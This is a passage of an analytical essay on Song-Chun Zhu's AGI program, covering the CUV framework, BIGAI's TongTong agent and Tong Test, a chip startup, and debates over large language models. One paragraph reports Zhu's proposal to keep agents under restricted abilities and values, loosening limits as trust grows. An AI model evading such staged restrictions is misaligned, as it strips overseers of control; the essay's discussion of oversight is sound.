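The letter U is easy to misread because its meaning changed between the essay and CUV. In the essay it stood for utility, the landscape of what a person values, which Zhu also called a potential function. In CUV, V represents values, and U is still described as "potential" but refers to what the agent can do.

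He and colleagues write the skills at time t as

U(t) = {u₁ with parameters θ₁(t), …, u_N with parameters θ_N(t)}.

Each skill takes a scene as input and produces an output, such as the name of an object. Learning changes the skill's parameters, which may be the weights of a neural network. The number of possible skills, N, can be enormous, but only those above a certain accuracy count as active.

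Suppose an agent in a kitchen is hungry. A "value selector" in C makes eating the current aim. A "skill selector" picks skills that might help, such as recognizing food and knowing that a stove heats a pot. C uses these skills to build a parse graph of the kitchen as it is, and another of the kitchen with a cooked meal in it. The path from the present graph to the desired one is the task, and the agent acts to complete it. In the essay, a task meant changing a fluent. CUV keeps this idea and adds an account of where the task comes from.

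Skills and values develop together through three levels:

| Level | What the agent values | What its skills add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its own health, safety, food and comfort | Movement, perception, basic language |
| + | Recognition, privacy, reputation, responsibility | Estimating other people's intentions and emotions |
| ++ | The good of a group or society, such as the rule of law | Communication within families, communities and nations |

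An agent moves up when it has satisfied its needs at the level below, much as in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Zhu and his colleagues support this order mainly with examples and a saying of Confucius. They let agents differ in their priorities, such as whether they prefer wealth or health. But the basic sequence does not explain why somebody would put the good of a group before food, as in a hunger strike.

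The closest precursor to CUV in the essay is the three-part model of a teacher's and a student's minds. Zhu and his colleagues also keep the "stopping problem", but they ask where one agent's development ends instead of where two minds settle.

The definition leaves out the "small data" half of Zhu's slogan. Skills may be deep neural networks, and an agent may acquire them by any method, including learning from "unlimited data". Image classification, which Zhu used to dismiss as a small task, is now one skill in U. Zhu and his colleagues regard this breadth as an advantage, because most existing methods of learning have a place in the framework. The breadth also makes the framework hard to test, because it is difficult to think of a learning system that CUV rules out. Newton's law of gravity, by comparison, rules out most of the orbits one could draw.

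### Giving machines a heart

Zhu's slogan for this program is 为机器立心, "giving machines a heart", which is also the title of his 2025 book. The Chinese word 心 means both heart and mind. In a July 2026 interview with Tencent's technology news service, Zhu said the phrase means giving an agent internal goals, the ability to judge values and a structure for understanding others.

A passage in the essay on 德, the character for virtue, points towards this. Zhu breaks the character into a crossroads on the left, ten eyes on the right and a heart underneath, and reads it as a choice that someone makes in the heart while other people watch and judge. CUV shifts the emphasis towards the heart. An agent starts with its own needs, and other people's opinions become one of the things it values at the next level.

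Zhu also draws a safety proposal from the framework. At a conference in 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked how people could keep such agents in check. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025) reports that Zhu proposed restricting an agent's abilities and values at first and loosening the limits gradually, as engineers keep a robot in a cage until they trust it. This requires engineers to know what the agent can do and what it wants. A separate list of values would help them if it controls the agent's behaviour. Where a skill is a large neural network, they would still have to test it to find out what else it can do.

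### TongTong

In the essay, the last step in building an artificial agent was to put it into an environment and a society, where it would have to find its own way to live. Zhu suggested that the agent could be a robot or a virtual character in a game. In January 2024, BIGAI presented a virtual character of this kind, TongTong (通通), which looks like a girl of three or four. The name comes from the Chinese word for "general".

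TongTong lives in a simulated environment with realistic physics and other agents. According to Zhu's abstract for his 2025 ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, TongTong's value system produces desires and goals, from which it generates plans and actions. Most chatbots wait for a request instead. BIGAI also built an operating system, TongOS, and a programming language, TongPL, for such agents. The interest in a special language may go back to Los Angeles, since *Dark, Beyond Deep* cites a 2019 UCLA dissertation that dealt partly with a "task-oriented programming language".

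The simulation is an odd fit for Zhu's ideas. In 2017 he complained that game-playing programs worked only in simple symbolic spaces, and he was proud that his experiments with chairs and shirts used the real world. A simulated kitchen is much richer than a Go board, but its programmers still decide which objects it contains and what can happen to them, so an agent's success there doesn't show that it can handle a real kitchen.

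BIGAI presented version 2.0 in April 2024 and version 3.0 in March 2026, at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing. Version 3.0 has improved spatial, cognitive and social abilities. BIGAI released it with 通脑 ("Tong brain"), an engine meant to connect agents like TongTong to physical robots. With this engine, the program returns to the problem of the UCLA robot that fetched a drink from the refrigerator.

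### Who measured the child's age

The ages that BIGAI assigns to TongTong do not rise steadily over time. In 2024, BIGAI compared version 2.0 with a child of five or six. A year later, Zhu's ICLR abstract put TongTong at the level of a three- or four-year-old. In July 2026, Tencent's introduction to its interview with Zhu again gave an age of five to six, but only for some cognitive and behavioural abilities and according to the team's own evaluation. The figures may refer to different versions or abilities, so they cannot show how much TongTong improved between 2024 and 2026.

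The 2025 figure was measured against the Tong Test, which BIGAI designed. The test covers vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, as well as values ranging from bodily needs to social ones. In one situation, a baby is crying on the floor, and the agent's reaction may reveal both its understanding and its values.

*The Tong Test* defines the start or the goal of a task as a set of states:

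φ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, for i = 1, …, k}.

Here s is a state of the simulated world, each f is a feature of that state, and t is the value the feature must have. For the goal "the ball is in the box", one feature could be the ball's position relative to the box. The colour of the wall is not among the features, so the agent can succeed whatever colour the wall is.

The state also includes agents' beliefs, represented as probabilities. Suppose Anna thinks the ball is in a basket, but somebody has moved it to a box. One task could be to return the ball to the basket, and another to change Anna's belief by telling her where it is. Only the first task changes the physical world. This puts the essay's physical and social fluents into a form that a computer can check.

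The test addresses part of Zhu's complaint about leaderboards, because changing the features or their values creates new tasks, so developers cannot simply tune a program to a fixed set of questions. But Zhu had also admitted in the essay that nobody could list the tasks people care about. The formula can generate an unlimited number of tasks, but it does not determine which of them a five-year-old should be able to do or how much each should count.

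BIGAI therefore built both the agent and its test, then announced the result. Neither the ICLR abstract nor the Tencent interview gives scores or describes a comparison group of children. Outside researchers have done little to check the claim, and until they do, the age is best read as the developers' own description of their system.

*Science* ran two items about the work in 2025. Tencent's introduction cites them as reports by the journal, but neither is a peer-reviewed study of what TongTong can do. One of them, "AI gets a mind of its own", published on 28 March, was almost certainly sponsored content. BIGAI's Chinese reprint ends with a line acknowledging the support of BIGAI itself and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu also heads, though the English text below it has no such line. The other, "Civilization in the making", which Peking University has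 reprinted, is about societies of AI agents. Its subtitle advertises an institute's "provocative AI experiments", so it may well be sponsored too.

### The chip company and the question of foresight

When discussing the crow's tiny power consumption in the essay, Zhu mentioned that more than a decade earlier he had told an audience at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that someone should build a chip for vision. In November 2026, 通芯智能, a company he initiated, announced several hundred million yuan in early funding. *朱松纯联手海光四代架构负责人创业，通芯智能获数亿元融资，主打原生AGI芯片架构* (王, 2026) lists BIGAI among the investors. The company's chief executive, Wang Haiyang, previously led the architecture of a fourth-generation chip at the Chinese company Hygon.

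The company plans what it calls a "native AGI architecture" instead of an improved graphics processor, the type of chip that usually runs neural networks. The money is for design work before the first chip goes into production, so there is no chip yet to compare with a crow for power consumption. A processor that handled parse graphs efficiently would combine two of the essay's ideas, but the plans that 王 describes concern large models in the cloud, robots and models of the physical world. The company is including large models even though Zhu denies that they can lead to AGI.

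None of this proves that the essay anticipated the future. The *Science* item suggests that it did, crediting Zhu's 2017 article with describing how the statistical models behind today's language models work like "stochastic parrots". Zhu compared the chatbots of 2017 to parrots, but the essay does not discuss large language models, and the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues introduced that phrase in 2021.

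Zhu described what he wanted to build and then directed the institute that built TongTong, CUV and the Tong Test. Their resemblance to the essay therefore shows that he kept to a plan, not that he anticipated them. It would be better evidence of foresight if researchers with no connection to him had reached the same design for their own reasons. The essay's early date does show that he did not invent the crow, the built-in values and the unified framework to win the Chinese government's support, because he had worked them out at UCLA three years before it gave him an institute.

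## How the essay was received in China and where its critics disagree

In the essay's introduction, Zhu predicted that students of deep learning would be unconvinced or angry, and asked them to wait until they had read the rest. It is hard to tell whether they were, because the record of the essay's first reception is thin, with no count of readers or reposts from 2017 and no reply by a named Chinese researcher. That record doesn't support any claim that the essay changed the debate in China.

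### The first readers

The earliest reactions came from people who heard the lecture in September 2017, and Zhu edited their questions before publishing them. One listener asked how a machine could become aware of itself. Zhu replied that a robot can easily track its own body through the sensors in its joints, but that knowing its own limits is much harder. In the ruins of the Fukushima nuclear plant, radiation might destroy part of a robot's memory or stop a joint from moving, and the robot would have to notice the damage and change its plans. Another listener wanted a mathematical tool to start with, now that everybody was training deep networks. Zhu declined to name one and compared research to looking for a lost key at night, when people crowd under the street lamp although the key may be elsewhere.

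Nobody in the published exchange defended deep learning. Wang Yunhong, who chaired the session and had invited Zhu, said that too much emphasis on it had made many doctoral students dependent on tools and damaged their ability to think. The audience was friendly, and its questions provide little information about the researchers Zhu was attacking.

The other dated early reaction is *Beauty of Human Learning & Intelligence*, an English-language blog post from January 2018 by a computer science graduate. The writer admired the section on the two conditions behind the crow's behaviour and praised "the elegance of his intelligence equation". Most of the post pairs Zhu with Ma Weidu, the founder of a Chinese museum, who had said on television that people first look after themselves, then build a reputation and finally seek peace. The writer accepted the story of the crow without question and read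 the essay largely as a philosophy of life.

Later evidence of the essay's reception is no easier to interpret. A copy of 马上科普尚尚's announcement of the lecture appeared on Tencent's developer site in May 2020. The Chinese title of Tang Jie's article on the next decade of AI, from the same year, begins with the same words as Zhu's, 浅谈人工智能, but this is not evidence that Tang had Zhu in mind, because 浅谈 ("a brief discussion") is a conventional show of modesty.

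### Critics with other remedies

The Beijing panel of May 2017 shows that the argument about deep learning had started before Zhu joined it. The panellists listed by 活动家 include academics, a vice-president of the internet company 360 and the head of a speech-recognition firm.

Two months later Adnan Darwiche, a colleague of Zhu's at UCLA, wrote *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017). Darwiche argues that a neural network fits a function, a rule that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. He thinks the surprise of the preceding years was that so many useful tasks need nothing more. But a function fitted to past cases is not enough by itself to answer questions about what would happen if somebody intervened, or what would have happened if things had gone differently, so Darwiche wants an explicit model of how the world works. Zhu agrees, and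 both worried that students were learning only one method. They disagree about animals. Darwiche thinks recognizing things falls short of human intelligence because animals can do it too, while Zhu thought a bird was already well ahead of what laboratories had built.

*迈向第三代人工智能* ("Towards the third generation of AI"), by Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang (2020) of Tsinghua University, is the closest parallel in China. They call the logic-based approach the first generation of AI and neural networks the second. They think that each approach imitates one side of the human mind and that neither can reach real intelligence alone. They propose combining the two, using knowledge as well as data, algorithms and computing power. One of their models keeps perception in vectors (lists of numbers) and reasoning in symbols, and has to translate between them. Another turns the symbols into vectors so that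 a network can process everything. A third combines both designs.

Zhang and his colleagues wanted to unite two methods, while Zhu proposed one grammar for six fields. Their goal commits them to less and leaves room for several designs. Zhu had admitted after his lecture that he also had to unite the two methods.

Tang, also at Tsinghua, drew on Zhang's program and expected the next advances to come from combining stored knowledge with reasoning, in what he called a cognitive graph. In 2020 this was fairly close to Zhu's position. But Tang had also helped found Zhipu, which became one of China's main developers of large language models, and his later career put him in opposition to Zhu.

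Xu Yingjin and Chen Meng, philosophers at Fudan University, make a complaint even closer to the essay's in *人工智能如何“说人话”？* ("How can AI speak human language?"). They object that techniques for processing language are not integrated with one another or with the rest of AI. They add that systems trained on big data depend on "exploiting" human intelligence, because people have already done the thinking that the data record, and that such systems handle metaphor, irony and puns badly. Large language models have since considerably weakened the point about irony and puns. The point about exploitation still describes how they learn, but it also helps explain why they work, since a model trained on a large share of what people have written starts with much of what was produced by the thousands of years of culture Zhu describes.

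### Zhu's case against the large models

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Zhu argued that large language models would not lead to AGI. By 2025 he had also turned this into an argument about national confidence. In *Song-Chun Zhu*, an article for a state-run news outlet, Yuan (2025) reports Zhu's view that the United States presents data, computing power and chips as barriers no other country can overcome. In this view, foreign companies then become discouraged, investors send their money to America, and the gap widens. Zhu dismissed China's "Battle of the Hundred Models" of 2023, when companies rushed to release their own chatbots, as expensive imitation.

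Zhu proposed three marks of general AI instead. It can do an unlimited range of tasks, notices for itself what needs doing, and bases its decisions on its own values. He still recommended "small data, big tasks", but in the same interview he listed China's huge supply of training data among its advantages. These statements are compatible given his view that China should try several routes at once, but the data supply is an argument for the method he was criticizing.

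Zhu went further on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which he had last attended in 2019. He blamed a "trio" of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington for presenting three errors as facts: that a large model is already AGI or nearly so, that AGI will emerge if developers keep adding data, parameters and computing power, and that AI may wipe out humanity. He complained that Chinese conferences repeat the American story and then invite Americans to tell it again. He said a large language model calculates the probabilities of word sequences and has no real understanding, reasoning or grasp of causes.

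Two of the claims in Zhu's talk are in tension. He said that the American government made Anthropic suspend foreign access to its most advanced models in June 2026, and he took this as proof that such models had become strategic assets. He also said that Anthropic exaggerates their danger to attract investors. Both could be true if officials believed the exaggeration, but then the order would be poor evidence of what the models can do. The fall in technology shares that summer is poor evidence too. An editor's note to the published talk mentions the fall when calling Zhu's judgment far-sighted, but share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, so a company's shares could be overpriced even if its system understood causes perfectly.

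Zhu was more measured when speaking to Tencent's reporter. He accepted that large models are useful for conversation, writing and help with coding, and denied only that this makes them AGI. He also granted that a bubble pays for infrastructure and attracts talent.

Chinese developers have argued the opposite in equally general terms. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told the business publication 暗涌 in 2023 that human intelligence might in essence be language. He suggested that what people experience as thinking might be the weaving of words, in which case a large language model could produce human-like intelligence. Zhu had written in 2017 that language is a set of empty symbols without a basis in perception and other minds. Tang addressed the essay's central concern, common sense, on the social network Weibo in December 2025. He thought training on huge amounts of data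 had already given large models common-sense knowledge of the world, and that more data, parameters and computation were still the most efficient way to improve the underlying model. Tencent's introduction to the Zhu interview describes leading Chinese companies as more cautious. They regard large models as the most efficient tool and business available now, whether or not they lead to AGI.

Liang agreed with Zhu about imitation, telling the same publication in 2024 that the real gap between China and America was between originality and copying. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the computing cost of the final training run at about 5.6 million dollars, far less than outsiders had thought necessary. This supported what Zhu told Yuan two weeks later, that computing power is not the only thing that matters and that better algorithms could make up for a lack of it. But it also complicated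 Zhu's argument, because DeepSeek had achieved this with a large language model.

### Whether learning carries over to new tasks

In the essay, Zhu compared a network trained for one task to a field of melons, from which nobody should expect beans. He now makes a similar point about students, saying that one who is given piles of test papers in advance but never builds up a structure of knowledge does not become generally capable.

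The hardest recent case for this view comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers that one can calculate from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

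determinant = ad − bc, permanent = ad + bc.

For larger tables, too, the formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs. With 20 rows, each has about 2.4 quintillion terms. The determinant can be computed in only a few thousand operations, because its minus signs allow the table to be simplified first. The AI systems proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed does not stay below any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

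Nobody had the answer, so no test paper contained it. The systems used whatever they took from their training to do something no person had managed in over forty years, so the comparison with a parrot fails here. However, the proofs don't support Liang's view of language or Tang's view of common sense in the same way. A machine working on a proof has a clear goal and a way to find its mistakes, because a proof is either valid or not, but it has neither for most of what happens in a kitchen.

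*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It was rewarded for correct answers and had no human examples of reasoning to copy. This training raised its success rate on an American mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 per cent. AlphaGo's development had likewise moved from imitating human examples to training towards a goal. Zhu's description of large models as passive pattern-matchers fits the first stage of their training much better than the later reinforcement learning stage.

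Four months before the proofs, Zhu replied that high scores on particular problems do not guarantee abilities that carry over reliably to an open environment. For that, he said, a system needs a stable picture of the world, causes, goals and values. This claim is weaker than the one about melons and beans, and easier to defend. Zhu accepts here that learning transfers, but questions how far that transfer can be trusted.

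### Whether the models understand what they see

In his 2025 book, Zhu called the large model a "brain in a vat", able to talk but with no real link from words to the world. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026), offers some evidence on this. The researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, which they built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The best five models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

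The lower figure is less dramatic than it looks, because a model with an independent 97 per cent chance of being right on each try would get all five right only about 86 per cent of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86), even if it had no particular difficulty with rephrased questions. The figure still matters for a robot, which has to be right many times in a row, as people usually are when telling a full cup from an empty one.

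The kind of mistake the best models made in this test is more awkward for Zhu. In 2017 he thought that deep learning could deal with what is visible in a scene but not with its "dark matter", which has to be inferred. Yet visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. This result does not support the idea that the models see well and reason badly. It also can't settle how well they infer what a picture leaves out, because the proportion depends on which questions the researchers included, and they did not design the exam around Zhu's categories.

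Zhu responded in 2026 by emphasizing social intelligence. Tencent's introduction reports his view that understanding intentions, reading between the lines and cooperating in complex groups are the last barrier to AGI, and that every current large model "hands in a blank paper" on them. Older results already contradict the second claim. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as the people, and sometimes better, at recognizing hints and false beliefs, such as Anna's mistaken belief that her ball is still in the basket. It did badly at spotting when somebody had accidentally said something tactless, apparently because it was reluctant to commit to a conclusion. The tests used short written stories, which are easier to understand than people in daily life. Zhu could reasonably say that nobody has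 shown such understanding over months in a real household, but that is a much weaker claim than his original one.

### Whether unification needs a grammar

Zhu predicted that vision, language and robotics would merge, and they have, though without And-Or graphs. Developers now build "vision-language-action" models, in which one network turns camera images and an instruction in words into a robot's movements.

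Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023) shows how this works. The researchers started with a network trained on pictures and text from the internet. They wrote each movement of a robot arm as a short string of numbers, so that the network could learn to produce movements the way it produced words. Asked for something to use as an improvised hammer, the robot picked up a rock. For somebody who was tired, it chose an energy drink. Zhu's laboratory had worked on nearly the same problems, with a table leg that could crack a nut and a visitor who needed another can. RT-2 could only recombine movements from its robot training and, unlike the UCLA algorithm, did not work out how to swing its tool. But nobody had to give it a list of physical quantities that might matter in choosing a hammer.

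*π0.5* (2025), from the American company Physical Intelligence, applied the method in homes that were not in the training data, where robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms. The developers had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing household tasks. In the first stage of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and the internet. This combines Zhu's two slogans, since a small amount of data about the task was enough only because the network had learned from so much other data. The network also outputs its next step in words, such as picking up a plate, before it produces the movements. Zhu wanted a parse graph to break a task into parts, and here ordinary language partly serves that purpose.

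Zhu told Tencent's reporter that robots had clearly improved, though he counts the enthusiasm for them among the recent bubbles. He argues that architecture sets a limit that no amount of data can overcome. He points out that different species have different cognitive architectures, and that training does not take an animal beyond the limits of its own. This is true of animals, but it doesn't establish where a particular neural network's limit lies. So far, developers have found out only by training larger networks. Zhu's own CUV framework allows neural networks to serve as skills. The remaining dispute is whether causes, goals and values need a separate structure that people design, or whether training can supply them too. It is also an open question whether people want a household robot to choose its own goals.

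In this light, Zhang's proposal to combine two methods looks better than Zhu's single grammar. Using a logical program to check a proof written by a neural network combines first-generation AI with second-generation AI, even if nobody has merged the two into one theory.

BIGAI's route is harder to compare with these systems. TongTong runs mainly in a simulation, and its developers' estimate of its age can't be compared with a robot's success in an unfamiliar kitchen. In its introduction, Tencent notes that TongTong has not yet proved commercially viable, and asks whether Zhu's choice is foresight or an untested academic bet. Zhu makes a similar complaint about the large-model companies, saying that their income does not cover their spending.
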